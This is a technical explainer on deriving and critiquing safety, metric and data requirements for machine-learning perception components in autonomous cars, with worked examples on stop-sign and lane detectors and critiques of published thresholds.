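For the context element, engineers divide the operational design domain (ODD) into partial operational domains, such as a highway in sunshine. They add conditions step by step, for example by merging in rain, until the parts together cover everything in the ODD that affects the model. They also record the conditions they judged irrelevant, such as air temperature.

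Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) found in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS gives no detailed guidance on structuring such requirements. The York syntax helps with that, but the only published evidence for it is one case study by its own designers.

### Concepts that resist definition

A precise requirement still depends on how its terms are defined. "Stop sign" causes little trouble because road authorities standardise the signs, but pedestrians vary, so developers have to decide whether "pedestrian" covers a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or a driver climbing out of a parked car.

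ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can specify a component completely. To see how much this assumption matters, Salay and Czarnecki scored the standard's recommended verification and testing methods, counting highly recommended methods twice. Without a specification, about half of the methods of each type remained usable, even for software whose workings people can interpret. With a specification but uninterpretable workings, like those of a typical neural network, 97% of the testing methods remained usable but only 26% of the verification methods. A specification for a neural network therefore seems useful mainly for testing.

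For concepts like "pedestrian", they propose a partial specification, a set of constraints that every answer must satisfy even though they do not settle every case. Let F be a classifier that answers yes or no for each image x. The constraints can take several forms:

- If a sufficient condition S(x) holds, then F(x) = yes. For example, a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected, is a pedestrian.
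- If F(x) = yes, then a necessary condition N(x) holds. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall.
- For an invariant g, a change to the image that should not affect the answer, F(g(x)) = F(x). For example, moving the picture one pixel to the right should make no difference.

Developers can use these constraints to check labels, penalise violations during training and catch implausible outputs in the car. The constraints don't settle cases where an image meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, including the images of the person in the wheelchair.

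The constraints also have exceptions, and Salay and Czarnecki claim only that their two conditions hold with high likelihood. For example, a detector might measure a pedestrian carrying a ladder upright as taller than 8 feet. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that invariants could cover snow or lighting, but heavy enough snow will hide any pedestrian. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe one way to set a limit, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for geometric changes to an image. Under that proposal, the model should still detect an object if a human driver can.

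Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge a deeper difficulty, the grounding problem. "Leg" and "torso" are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian". They suggest using wire-frame models of the body, which people can understand and software can compare with an image. These models still learn partly from examples.

A safety requirement can sometimes avoid a difficult concept such as "pedestrian". A planner that only has to avoid collisions may need only the categories "object" and "no object", which Salay and Czarnecki think engineers may be able to specify completely. However, these categories don't distinguish the objects that might suddenly step into the road. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest treating everything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the model's confidence is low. This is safer, but it could make the car very cautious around bins and bollards.

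*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, 2019) proposes building a model of a concept such as "pedestrian" from sources outside the dataset. Developers could compare their dataset with this "universally accepted benchmark" to find what is missing, such as wheelchair users. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe a later version in which Barzamini and Rahimi collect related concepts and their variations, partly by automated language processing, and check how many appear in the data. Universal acceptance seems optimistic, however, since people may reasonably disagree about whether a child on a scooter is a pedestrian.

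Aravantinos and Diehl proposed in 2018 to replace low-level requirements with the training datasets, network designs and training settings, so that the data would define concepts such as "pedestrian". This is partly right, because people also learn what a pedestrian is from examples, and Salay and Czarnecki accept that such categories need examples. But people have to label the examples, and their labels can be inconsistent. In an experiment that Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average their second labels matched only 81% of their first.

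This figure is for web pages, and the figure for street scenes may be much better. But if labellers give the same item different labels at different times, the data do not define one stable concept. A dataset without wheelchair users also leaves open whether they count as pedestrians. A written rule can settle this, and the instructions to labellers are a natural place for it.

### Coordinates, timing and confidence at the interface

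Hawkins's sign detector draws a box in the image, with corners measured in pixels, but its position error limit of 1.2 metres is measured on the road. Some part of the system has to convert pixels to road positions using the camera's position and angle. If the camera is turned sideways by one degree, a sign 80 metres away appears about 1.4 metres from its true position, which exceeds the limit even when the box is perfect. The interface requirement should therefore state the permitted mounting error, the origin and axes of the coordinates, and which part performs the conversion.

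Delay can use up the same allowance. A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in 100 milliseconds, so after that delay even a perfectly measured position is out of date by that distance. The tracker can correct for this if each output is timestamped with the time of exposure rather than the time processing finished.

Confidence scores also need a definition. Li and colleagues give the example of a steering angle "at confidence score of -0.90", but the minus sign could be a mistake or the scale could include negative values. If a score of 0.9 is meant as a probability, about 90% of detections with that score should be correct. The interface requirement should specify whether "correct" refers to the sign's presence, type or position, and in which conditions the developers checked the scores against actual accuracy. Scores that are accurate in daylight may be far too high in fog. These details matter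 even more if another component uses the score to determine when to slow down.

The component also needs a way to report that it cannot evaluate an image. If its pre-processing code rejects a dark frame and returns an empty list, the tracker will treat this as "no stop sign" rather than "unknown". A separate status signal, preferably with a reason, prevents this.

Such a signal covers only the problems the component can recognise. A sharp, well-lit picture of a sign buried in snow passes every check on image quality, even if snow is outside the ODD. Engineers have to decide whether the component or another part of the car should detect each kind of departure from the ODD.

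### How an unstated assumption becomes a gap in the data

Suppose a supplier assumes that motion blur will stay below 20 pixels but does not tell the car maker. Its staff then clean a dataset of 10,000 images by deleting those over the limit. Cameras need longer exposures in the dark, so most of the deleted images come from night driving. The deletions make up only 3.5% of the dataset, but if the blur was worst on rainy nights, those 350 images include nearly all of the 400 taken in those conditions.

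With 50 such images left, even an error-free test supports only the claim that the error rate on rainy nights is below about 6%, compared with 0.75% for all 400. The car does not reject blurred images, because nobody told its maker that it should. In service, the detector will therefore receive the kind of image that the supplier deleted.

If the supplier had written the limit into the interface requirements, the maker could have chosen between rejecting blurred images, accepting that the car would often slow down or stop on rainy nights, and asking the supplier to keep them in the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that suppliers report how much data they discard during cleaning, but here a total of 3.5% would have hidden the problem, so the report would need to break down the deletions by condition.

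Mounting height can cause the same problem. A supplier that collects all its images from ordinary cars may never mention height, and the maker may later fit the detector to a van, where the camera sits much higher. Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend recording the conditions that engineers judged irrelevant. A reviewer can then challenge an entry such as "camera height has no effect". Without that entry, the reviewer is much less likely to notice that nobody considered height.

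## Turning component requirements into model metrics and thresholds

SR1 requires the sign detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames. To check a requirement like this, a developer needs a metric (a formula for scoring the model's answers against labels) and a threshold (the score the model has to reach). The usual metrics come from research on image recognition rather than safety engineering, so engineers who adopt them can fail to test part of the original requirement.

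### Recall, precision and accuracy

Most metrics start from four counts. Suppose a developer tests the sign detector on 1,000 frames, of which 200 contain a stop sign:

| | Detector reports a sign | Detector reports no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 190 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| No sign present | 8 false positives (FP) | 792 true negatives (TN) |

Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the standard formulas:

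- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real signs that the detector finds. Here it is 190/200, or 95%.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported signs that are real. Here it is 190/198, or 96%.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all answers that are right. Here it is 982/1,000, or 98.2%.

This detector is at the limits of SR1 and SR2, since it finds 95% of the signs and reports a sign in 1% of the empty frames. Recall expresses SR1 almost directly. Pai's limit for the aircraft system, a 10% chance of missing the sign in any one image, is likewise equivalent to a recall requirement of 90%.

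Precision is a much worse metric for SR2 because it depends on how common signs are. On a road where only 2% of frames contain a sign, the same detector would produce 19 true detections and about 10 false ones in 1,000 frames, so its precision would drop to 66%. A precision threshold therefore means little unless the requirement also states what share of the test frames contain a sign. Accuracy is even less useful here, since a detector that never reported a sign would be right in 98% of the frames on that road.

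### From a lane-keeping hazard to model thresholds

In their case study of a lane-keeping car, Shahbeigi and colleagues carry a requirement all the way from the hazard to thresholds for the model. The car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at 31 metres per second (about 70 mph) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The requirements become more specific at each level:

1. **System.** The car stays within its safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
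2. **Perception.** The error in the car's estimated sideways position does not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. When the detector finds no markings, the lane tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames.
3. **Component.** Four requirements limit the detector's errors, including long runs without a detection.
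4. **Model.** Accuracy is at least 0.889, recall is above 0.910, precision is above 0.995, and the mean squared error of correctly detected markings is below 0.66 metres.

The perception limits are easier to justify than the model thresholds because they are easy to relate to the road. A centred car has 0.95 metres of lane on each side, so a position error of 0.66 metres leaves a margin of 0.29 metres.

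Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the accuracy threshold from an initial probability P that the model gets a frame wrong. They assume that this probability grows by 5% with each further frame, to allow for errors that persist. They require the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and report that the initial P must then be below 0.027, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973.

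They leave the full derivation to later work, but multiplying the 143 probabilities together reproduces their figure:

P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P = P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P ≈ 0.027.

If this is how they did it, the calculation is wrong. From the 76th frame on, the individual "probabilities" exceed 1, and the last is about 27. The safety target also has almost no effect on the answer. If we replace 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 1, which would allow the car to fail every time, the formula still requires P to be below 0.031.

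Other assumptions about how errors persist give very different answers:

| Assumption about the 143 frames | Highest tolerable error rate per frame | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability grows by 5% a frame without limit (as published) | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| The same growth, but capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Errors are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Any error lasts for the whole run | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Practically 1 |

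The required accuracy can thus take almost any value, depending on an assumption that nobody has measured. Shahbeigi and colleagues call their growth model conservative, but it represents persistent errors poorly. With P at 0.027, the chance of another error in the frame after an error is only 2.8% in their model. If that chance were 90% throughout the run, the probability of 143 wrong frames would be about 9 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly 14 times the limit. They do say that developers must eliminate fully systematic errors, which recur with certainty, because no probability target can address them.

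The paper also doesn't show the step before this calculation, from the perception limit, which applies to an hour, to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which applies to a run of 143 frames. At 100 frames a second, an hour contains about 2,500 such runs. If each had a failure probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 300 times the perception limit.

Shahbeigi and colleagues relax the threshold from 0.973 to a final value of 0.889 after balancing it against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This roughly quadruples the permitted error rate, from 2.7% to 11.1%. A good lane tracker might well justify the increase, but they do not quantify what the mitigations contribute.

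### The recall, precision and position limits

For recall and precision, Shahbeigi and colleagues also use the 94-frame limit on extrapolation, and conclude that the model may report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames. This figure is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it assumes that frames are independent, unlike the 0.027 they combine it with. It also includes true negatives, which are frames with no marking to find. A better model cannot reduce those, so whether the limit is met depends partly on the road.

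The paper then explores combinations of errors that satisfy both bounds and arrives at a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995. The two bounds alone would allow lower values. If the model reports markings in 20.2% of frames and all its errors are misses, its recall can be as low as 0.88. If all its errors are false detections, its precision can be as low as 0.87. The published thresholds must therefore also depend on a choice about how to divide the errors between misses and false detections, which the paper does not explain.

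The accuracy limit of 0.889 is also redundant, because any model that meets the recall and precision limits has an accuracy of at least 0.905. That minimum applies when there are no true negatives, in which case accuracy equals 1 / (1/recall + 1/precision − 1). True negatives can only raise it. However, an accuracy of 0.905 allows errors in over 9% of frames, well above the 2.7% used to set the recall and precision limits. On a highway with markings in nearly every frame, a recall of 0.91 means missing them in about 9% of frames.

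The position limit has a problem with units. A mean squared error averages squared errors, so its unit is square metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error can reach 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. Squaring 0.66 metres would give a limit of 0.44 square metres.

Even with that correction, an average over a test drive does not limit the worst case. Suppose a model places markings within 10 centimetres in 99% of frames and is off by 2 metres in the rest. Its mean squared error is only 0.05 square metres, but if the bad frames come in runs of 144, the car breaks the perception requirement about every two and a half minutes. *LSM* (2024), a safety metric for lane detection, reflects the hazard more closely. Its tolerance depends on the widths of the lane and the vehicle, and a deviation lowers the score only if it persists over a minimum distance.

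The case study's numbers are therefore not safe to reuse, but other work can safely reuse its structure, which links each model threshold to a component requirement and a written reason. These links and reasons make it possible to find the weak step and redo it. The simplest repair is probably to skip the conversion to accuracy and measure the longest run of bad frames directly on recorded drives.

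### Box overlap and average precision

Accuracy suits questions with a yes-or-no answer for each frame. A sign detector also has to say where the sign is, so developers need a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the predicted and true boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover.

If a sign fills a box of 40 by 40 pixels and the model draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes overlap by 1,200 square pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Developers often accept a detection if its IoU is at least 0.5.

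The model also gives each detection a confidence score, and the car ignores detections below some confidence threshold. Lowering this threshold lets through more real signs but usually more false ones too, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. Plotting precision p against recall r for every possible threshold gives the precision–recall curve. *Going Deeper Into Face Detection* (2021) describes average precision (AP) as similar to the area under that curve:

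AP = ∫ p(r) dr, with r running from 0 to 1.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for all object classes. Some evaluations also average over several IoU thresholds. Others sample the precision-recall curve instead of measuring the area under it. For example, *A Ranking-based, Balanced Loss Function Unifying Classification and Localisation in Object Detection* (2020) uses ten recall values from 0.1 to 1.0. A requirement that specifies an mAP should therefore also specify the IoU threshold and the method of calculation.

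AP is convenient for comparing research models because nobody has to choose a confidence threshold first, but this is a drawback for a safety requirement. A working detector usually needs a threshold, and *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out that AP does not indicate which one to use. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) shows three detectors with the same AP and very different precision–recall curves, so AP alone is not enough to tell whether a detector's main weakness is missed objects, false ones or badly placed boxes.

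### How a detector can pass MLR1 and fail SR1

Hawkins's first machine-learning requirement, MLR1, requires the stop-sign detector to have a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. He treats this score as a weighted combination of the three safety requirements, which cover missed signs (SR1), false detections (SR2) and position (SR3). He says developers must justify the threshold against all three, but the example does not include that justification.

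A detector can pass MLR1 and still fail SR1. Suppose it finds the sign in 92 of every 100 frames containing one and never reports a false sign. It cannot find the sign in the other eight frames at any confidence threshold, perhaps because a branch hides part of it. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, where the precision-recall curve ends, so its AP is 0.92. That is enough to pass MLR1, but SR1 requires 95%.

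The area under the curve cannot exceed the highest recall that the detector reaches. An AP of 0.90 therefore guarantees only 90% recall, and only at the lowest confidence threshold, where false detections may be very common. Raising the required AP to 0.95 would not solve this, because a detector with an AP of 0.97 could still find only 85% of signs at the confidence threshold that the car uses.

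The averaging in mAP can hide an even larger failure. Hawkins's dataset has 43 classes of traffic sign. If a detector has an AP of 0.50 for stop signs and 0.95 for each of the other 42 classes, its mAP is 0.94. MLR1 refers only to stop signs, so the mean should include only that class, but a supplier might easily report the mean for all 43.

SR3 allows a position error of 1.2 metres on the road, whereas IoU measures overlap in the image. With a camera that has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears about 16 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the model draws the box 17 pixels wide and 17 high, the IoU can still be 0.89. But if the system estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign at about 75 metres, an error of nearly 5 metres.

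Hawkins proposes showing that a box with too low an IoU also breaks the distance requirement, which would show that the IoU limit is not needlessly strict. To show that the limit is strict enough, developers need to show that every box that breaks the distance requirement also has too low an IoU. The 17-pixel box breaks the distance requirement but meets any IoU limit up to 0.88.

Three separate thresholds would be safer than one composite score. At the confidence threshold used in the car, developers could require a recall of at least 95% for signs within 80 metres, false detections in fewer than 1% of frames without a sign, and a position error below 1.2 metres in a stated share of detections. They could still use mAP to compare early candidates. Hawkins selects the final model by considering how a missed sign and a false detection would each affect the car, which requires separate error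 rates.

### Performance and robustness requirements

MLR1 is a performance requirement, which specifies how well the model must do its task. A robustness requirement specifies the range of conditions in which it must keep doing so. Hawkins's MLR2 requires the model to satisfy MLR1 across these features:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
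| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Sign damage | None, minor, severe |

The wording leaves unclear whether the model must reach 0.90 in each condition or only over all the images. If a tenth of the images showed heavy fog, a detector that finds 99% of signs in ordinary weather but only 60% in heavy fog would meet a minimum recall of 95% measured over all the images.

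AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. Shahbeigi and colleagues instead attach each performance requirement to named parts of the operational design domain, and count a model as robust if it meets the requirements in all of those parts. This seems better, mainly because it makes it harder to pool results across conditions. It also lets engineers set different thresholds for different conditions. For example, a car that slows to 20 mph in fog can confirm a sign over ten frames and brake gently to a stop within about 16 metres, so its detector does not need to find signs 80 metres away.

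When it comes to testing in fog, Hawkins wants to show that the model spots stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. This is in effect a second standard, and it is not equivalent to an mAP of 0.90. A good driver might do much worse than that in dense fog, and a model could reach 0.90 in light fog while missing signs that any driver would see. A robustness requirement should state which of the two standards applies.

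### Weighting errors by their consequences

Every metric so far gives a missed sign the same weight whether it is 15 or 70 metres away. Shahbeigi and Hawkins warn that high or low recall does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation, partly because the danger of a miss depends on the situation. For example, missing a speed limit sign is more dangerous on a busy highway than on an empty one.

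Researchers have therefore proposed metrics that account for criticality. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines criticality as how necessary it is to perceive an object to avoid a dangerous situation. For example, a vehicle that is behind the car and driving in the opposite direction has almost no criticality.

One way to measure criticality is the braking that an error would demand. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do this for missed and falsely detected vehicles. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with reaction time t needs a deceleration of

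a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

They assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 30 mph, a car that detects a stopped vehicle 50 metres ahead then needs to brake at about 2 m/s², which is comfortable. If it detects the vehicle only at 20 metres, it needs 5.6 m/s², which they classify as critical. Their metric for a missed object is the highest deceleration the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a false object, they multiply the average deceleration by how long the object persists, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily.

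This can change which system looks better. On nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded street scenes, the CenterPoint detector produced more false cars than a rival, AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239). But AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary slowing in total. The ranking also depends on the recordings. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint would have caused more than twice as much unnecessary slowing as AB3DMOT.

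The extra information depends on assumptions. Kaul and colleagues first have to decide which objects the car could hit. One test, which considers everywhere the vehicles could plausibly move, keeps 98% of the missed objects, while a stricter test based on a single predicted path keeps only 2%. With the broader test, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were not in the car's path. They also count an object as missed if the detector places it more than 2 metres from its true position, although a real car might cope with an error of 2.1 metres. They tested every detector at the same confidence threshold, even though that threshold does not mean the same thing for each detector. They recommend using the metrics to find errors worth investigating, not for safety certification.

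#### How the weighted metrics compare with standard ones

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare standard metrics with one that penalises errors which make an object look safer than it is. If a truck is 20 metres ahead, placing it at 22 metres is more dangerous than placing it at 18, but IoU can be the same for both. Their safety score multiplies the share of the object that the predicted box covers, as seen from the car, by a factor that falls below 1 if the box places the object's nearest points too far away. They average this score with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard composite, to get NDS-USC.

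In their earlier simulations, the absolute correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS-USC. The safety score alone reached only 0.81, so the improvement came from combining it with NDS. This makes sense because the safety score covers only objects that the detector found, while NDS also accounts for missed and false ones. When Liao and colleagues compared detectors on nuScenes, PGD and BEVFusion did well on standard metrics but looked weaker on the safety score.

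These correlations favour a metric that the researchers designed, and the collisions were simulated. Another of their experiments is perhaps more convincing. They retrained a system that both detects objects and plans the car's path, giving more weight during training to the parts of each object nearest the car. The collision rate, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but NDS also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team that selected models by NDS would have rejected the model with the lower collision rate.

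Models that score better on a standard metric can sometimes perform worse in use. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) compared the usual lane-detection scores, accuracy and F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall), with a metric based on how far the car drifts sideways when it steers by the detected lanes. The correlations were −0.55 or lower. Sato took this to mean that some improvements in the usual scores may have made driving worse.

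None of these results gives an engineer a threshold. A correlation can help rank detectors, but it does not show which score is good enough for a hazard rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Liao and colleagues try to go further by assuming that collisions at an intersection fall linearly as a weighted version of mAP rises. With their chosen values, an improvement of 7.5 points removes 2.8 collisions a year. If automated cars had already cut collisions to 1.4 a year, the same improvement would give a prediction of −1.4, which is impossible. They acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions and present it as a first attempt.

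*EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together because a wrongly detected lane can change which objects matter. It similarly warns that it cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

Stop signs need a further adjustment because the main danger is a collision with crossing traffic, not with the sign. A metric based on possible collisions with the detected object would give little or no weight to a missed stop sign at the roadside, even if a lorry were about to cross the junction. Developers could instead use the distance to the stop line as R in the braking formula and calculate the deceleration the car needs when it first confirms the sign. The requirement could then limit how often this deceleration exceeds, say, 3 m/s². Such a limit is much closer to the original hazard than an mAP of 0.90, but the deceleration depends on the car's speed, its reaction time and the position of the line,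 so the test data must record all three.

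## What a data requirement is and how it is derived

A data requirement is a written statement of a property that the datasets must have so that developers can build a model that meets its safety requirements and check that it does. For example, the test recordings must include the car's speed.

Hawkins and colleagues claim only that suitable data make such a model possible. Developers can still build a bad one, for example by choosing an unsuitable network.

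### Sufficient requirements and satisfied requirements

Hawkins and colleagues split the argument about data into two claims. The first is that the data requirements are sufficient, meaning that datasets which met them would make an adequate model possible. Developers support this claim with a justification report, which typically relies on expert review and statistical analysis. The second is that the actual datasets satisfy the requirements. To support it, developers check the datasets and keep a log of how they collected, processed and supplemented the data.

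It is easy to satisfy a requirement that is not sufficient. Three examples come from Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*:

- The real-world test dataset has at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation datasets have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated.
- The annotated pedestrians are no more than 70% hidden.

These are easy to check, and the paper provides test cases for the last two, such as a pedestrian who is 70.1% hidden, which fails. But the 2,200 frames could all come from 73 seconds of one drive. Ten thousand annotated pictures of an empty motorway would meet the second requirement, and a dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would meet the third. Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate, which is much harder than counting them.

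A requirement can also be sufficient but impossible to satisfy. Images of every sign in all weathers, at all distances and from all angles would probably be enough for any detector, but nobody could collect them.

### Two lists of data properties

AMLAS requires developers to consider four properties: relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine, and only accuracy and completeness appear by name in both lists. The failures in this table are illustrative.

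| Property | Listed in | A stop-sign dataset that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Both | Boxes cut off part of the sign |
| Completeness | Both | There are no images from night driving |
| Relevance | AMLAS | Some photographs come from a drone |
| Balance | AMLAS | There are 5,000 speed limit signs and 40 stop signs |
| Representativeness | ISO/PAS 8800 | Half the images show fog, which drivers meet 2% of the time |
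| Independence | ISO/PAS 8800 | Frames of the same sign are in both the training and test data |
| Correctness | ISO/PAS 8800 | The label on a give-way sign is "stop" |
| Integrity | ISO/PAS 8800 | A copying fault has changed some labels |
| Temporality | ISO/PAS 8800 | The images are older than the current sign design |
| Traceability | ISO/PAS 8800 | Nobody knows which camera took which image |
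| Verifiability | ISO/PAS 8800 | Nobody recorded the weather, so nobody can count the foggy images |

The two lists overlap more than the property names suggest. AMLAS has no property called independence, but it requires that the verification data be kept from the developers, which serves much the same purpose. ISO/PAS 8800 lets teams add properties, so they can include balance.

The same word can also mean different things in different documents. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), which covers all industries, "accuracy" means that the data have enough detail for their use, and "completeness" means that nothing is missing or lost. A dataset with no night images could arguably be complete in that sense if no files had been lost. A data requirement should therefore define the property it refers to.

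### Four properties in one small dataset

Relevance, completeness, balance and representativeness are the easiest data properties to confuse. Suppose a team has 120 images of stop signs, all taken with the intended camera on the intended type of road. The ODD includes clear weather, rain and fog, by day and by night.

| Weather | Day | Night | Total | Share expected in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
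| Clear | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80% |
| Rain | 20 | 20 | 40 | 15% |
| Fog | 40 | 0 | 40 | 5% |

This dataset is relevant, because every image could have come from the car in operation. It is balanced across types of weather, but not between day and night. It is complete if the requirement lists weather and light separately, but not if the requirement lists their combinations, because the dataset has no images of fog at night. It is not representative, because a representative set of 120 images would have 96 clear, 18 rainy and 6 foggy.

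No dataset can be both balanced and representative across these three types of weather, and the choice affects what a test can show. Six foggy images without an error support only the claim that the error rate in fog is below about 39%, whereas 40 support a limit of about 7%. However, the overall error rate on the balanced set is a poor guide to the error rate in an ordinary week's driving. The team can set different requirements for different datasets, and Hawkins advises against balancing verification data the way developers balance development data.

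Fixing one property of a dataset can make another worse. If the team filled the gap with 20 foggy night images from a camera on top of a lorry, the dataset would contain every combination but would no longer be fully relevant.

### Whether the training data are themselves the requirements

In aviation, high-level requirements specify what software must do, and low-level requirements specify how the programmer should do it. Banks and Ashmore (2019) argue in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that, for a learned component, the training data take the place of the low-level requirements.

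They then take seven checks that DO-178C, a key aviation software standard, applies to low-level requirements and convert them into nine areas in which engineers need confidence in the data. The data should:

1. relate to the intent of the high-level requirements
2. contain no bias
3. be sufficient
4. be correct in form and meaning
5. cover both normal and abnormal behaviour
6. be consistent with themselves
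7. conform to standards
8. be compatible with the computer that will run the model
9. be verifiable.

One example is a drone that uses four inputs to detect whether it has landed. The data should cover abnormal behaviour by including cases where one sensor fails, such as an altimeter that reads 100 feet while the other inputs indicate a landing. The data should also be self-consistent, which means similar readings should not have different labels. However, a very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce readings similar to those in flight. In that case, the drone may need another sensor rather than more data.

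Banks and Ashmore infer that their nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, because each of the seven traditional checks corresponds to at least one area. This mapping does not show that every area is necessary. Freedom from bias, for instance, may well be necessary, but it corresponds only to algorithmic correctness, which two other areas also support. Without it, each of the seven checks would still correspond to at least one area.

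In AMLAS, by contrast, engineers judge the data against separate written requirements. Banks and Ashmore also want to compare the data with the intent of the high-level requirements. The main difference is whether each project needs its own written data requirements to link the high-level requirements to the data.

Treating training data as low-level requirements, as Banks and Ashmore do, probably stretches the term. A low-level requirement specifies what a programmer should write, but two teams can train on the same images and get models that behave differently in fog. Banks and Ashmore accept that behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. An image does not indicate which of its features matter, either. Treating the data as requirements is still useful, because deleting 350 blurred images would then change the requirements, and someone should have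 to approve it.

### Two ways to derive data requirements

One way to derive data requirements is to start from the model safety requirements and the ODD. For each term in them, engineers ask what the data must contain for a model to learn it and a tester to check it. For example, if a model must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, labellers need to know which part of the body marks that position. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the part closest to the roadway. If a car drives at all hours, the data must include scenes in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and under urban street lighting.

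The ODD can imply a data requirement that nobody writes down. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. The model was for patients of both sexes, so they think its developers should have had an explicit requirement on the balance of men and women in the data.

The other route, dataset safety analysis, starts from possible defects in the dataset and asks how each could lead to a violation of a safety requirement. Engineers can do this with methods they already use on hardware and software. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for instance, uses guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to prompt ideas. For the stop-sign detector it might produce:

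| Guideword | Defect | Requirement at risk | Resulting data requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No temporary stop signs at roadworks | SR1 (missed signs) | A minimum number of roadworks sites |
| Less | Cleaning removes most images of rainy nights | MLR2 (robustness) | A limit on deletions in each condition |
| Wrong | Labellers box only the visible part of a sign | SR3 (position) | Boxes that contain the whole sign |

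Abbaspour and colleagues describe three other methods. Fault tree analysis starts from a known failure, such as missing signs on rainy nights, and works back to causes in the data. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works through each step, such as labelling, to identify how it could go wrong and what would happen if it did. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions, such as retraining a model after the mix of incoming data has shifted.

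They recommend using all four, because each has a weakness. HAZOP relies on expert judgement, fault trees need a hazard that somebody has already identified, FMEA can miss failures that interact, and STPA produces more scenarios than a team can easily prioritise. Deriving data requirements from the model safety requirements has a different weakness, because it cannot recover anything those requirements have lost.

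### Deriving DR1 to DR5

For example, Hawkins derives five data requirements for the sign detector (DR1 to DR5) from MLR1 (the minimum mAP) and MLR2 (the robustness requirement). Hawkins only implies some of the origins in the last column.

| | Property | Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Relevance | All images are "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera | The camera and its mounting |
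| DR2 | Relevance | All signs in the images are ones found on UK roads, as defined in the 2016 traffic sign regulations | The ODD |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Every bounding box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | MLR1, because mAP depends on box overlap |
| DR4 | Balance | Every sign in the regulations has the same number of samples | MLR1, because models learn rare signs badly |
| DR5 | Completeness | There are samples for each viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | MLR2 |

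A team could satisfy all five requirements with a poor dataset. DR4 sets no minimum number of images, so one image of each sign would meet it. DR5 does not mention the type of sign, although Hawkins's explanation does, so all the images of heavy fog could show speed limit signs. DR5 also does not specify who decides which combinations are viable. DR3 covers the box but not the name, so a stop sign labelled "give way" would pass.

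The most serious gap in the data requirements is distance. SR1 applies to signs up to 80 metres away, but MLR1 and MLR2 don't include distance, so the data requirements don't either. A dataset in which every sign is within 30 metres could meet DR1 to DR5. Developers should therefore check their data requirements against the original allocated requirements as well as the model safety requirements.

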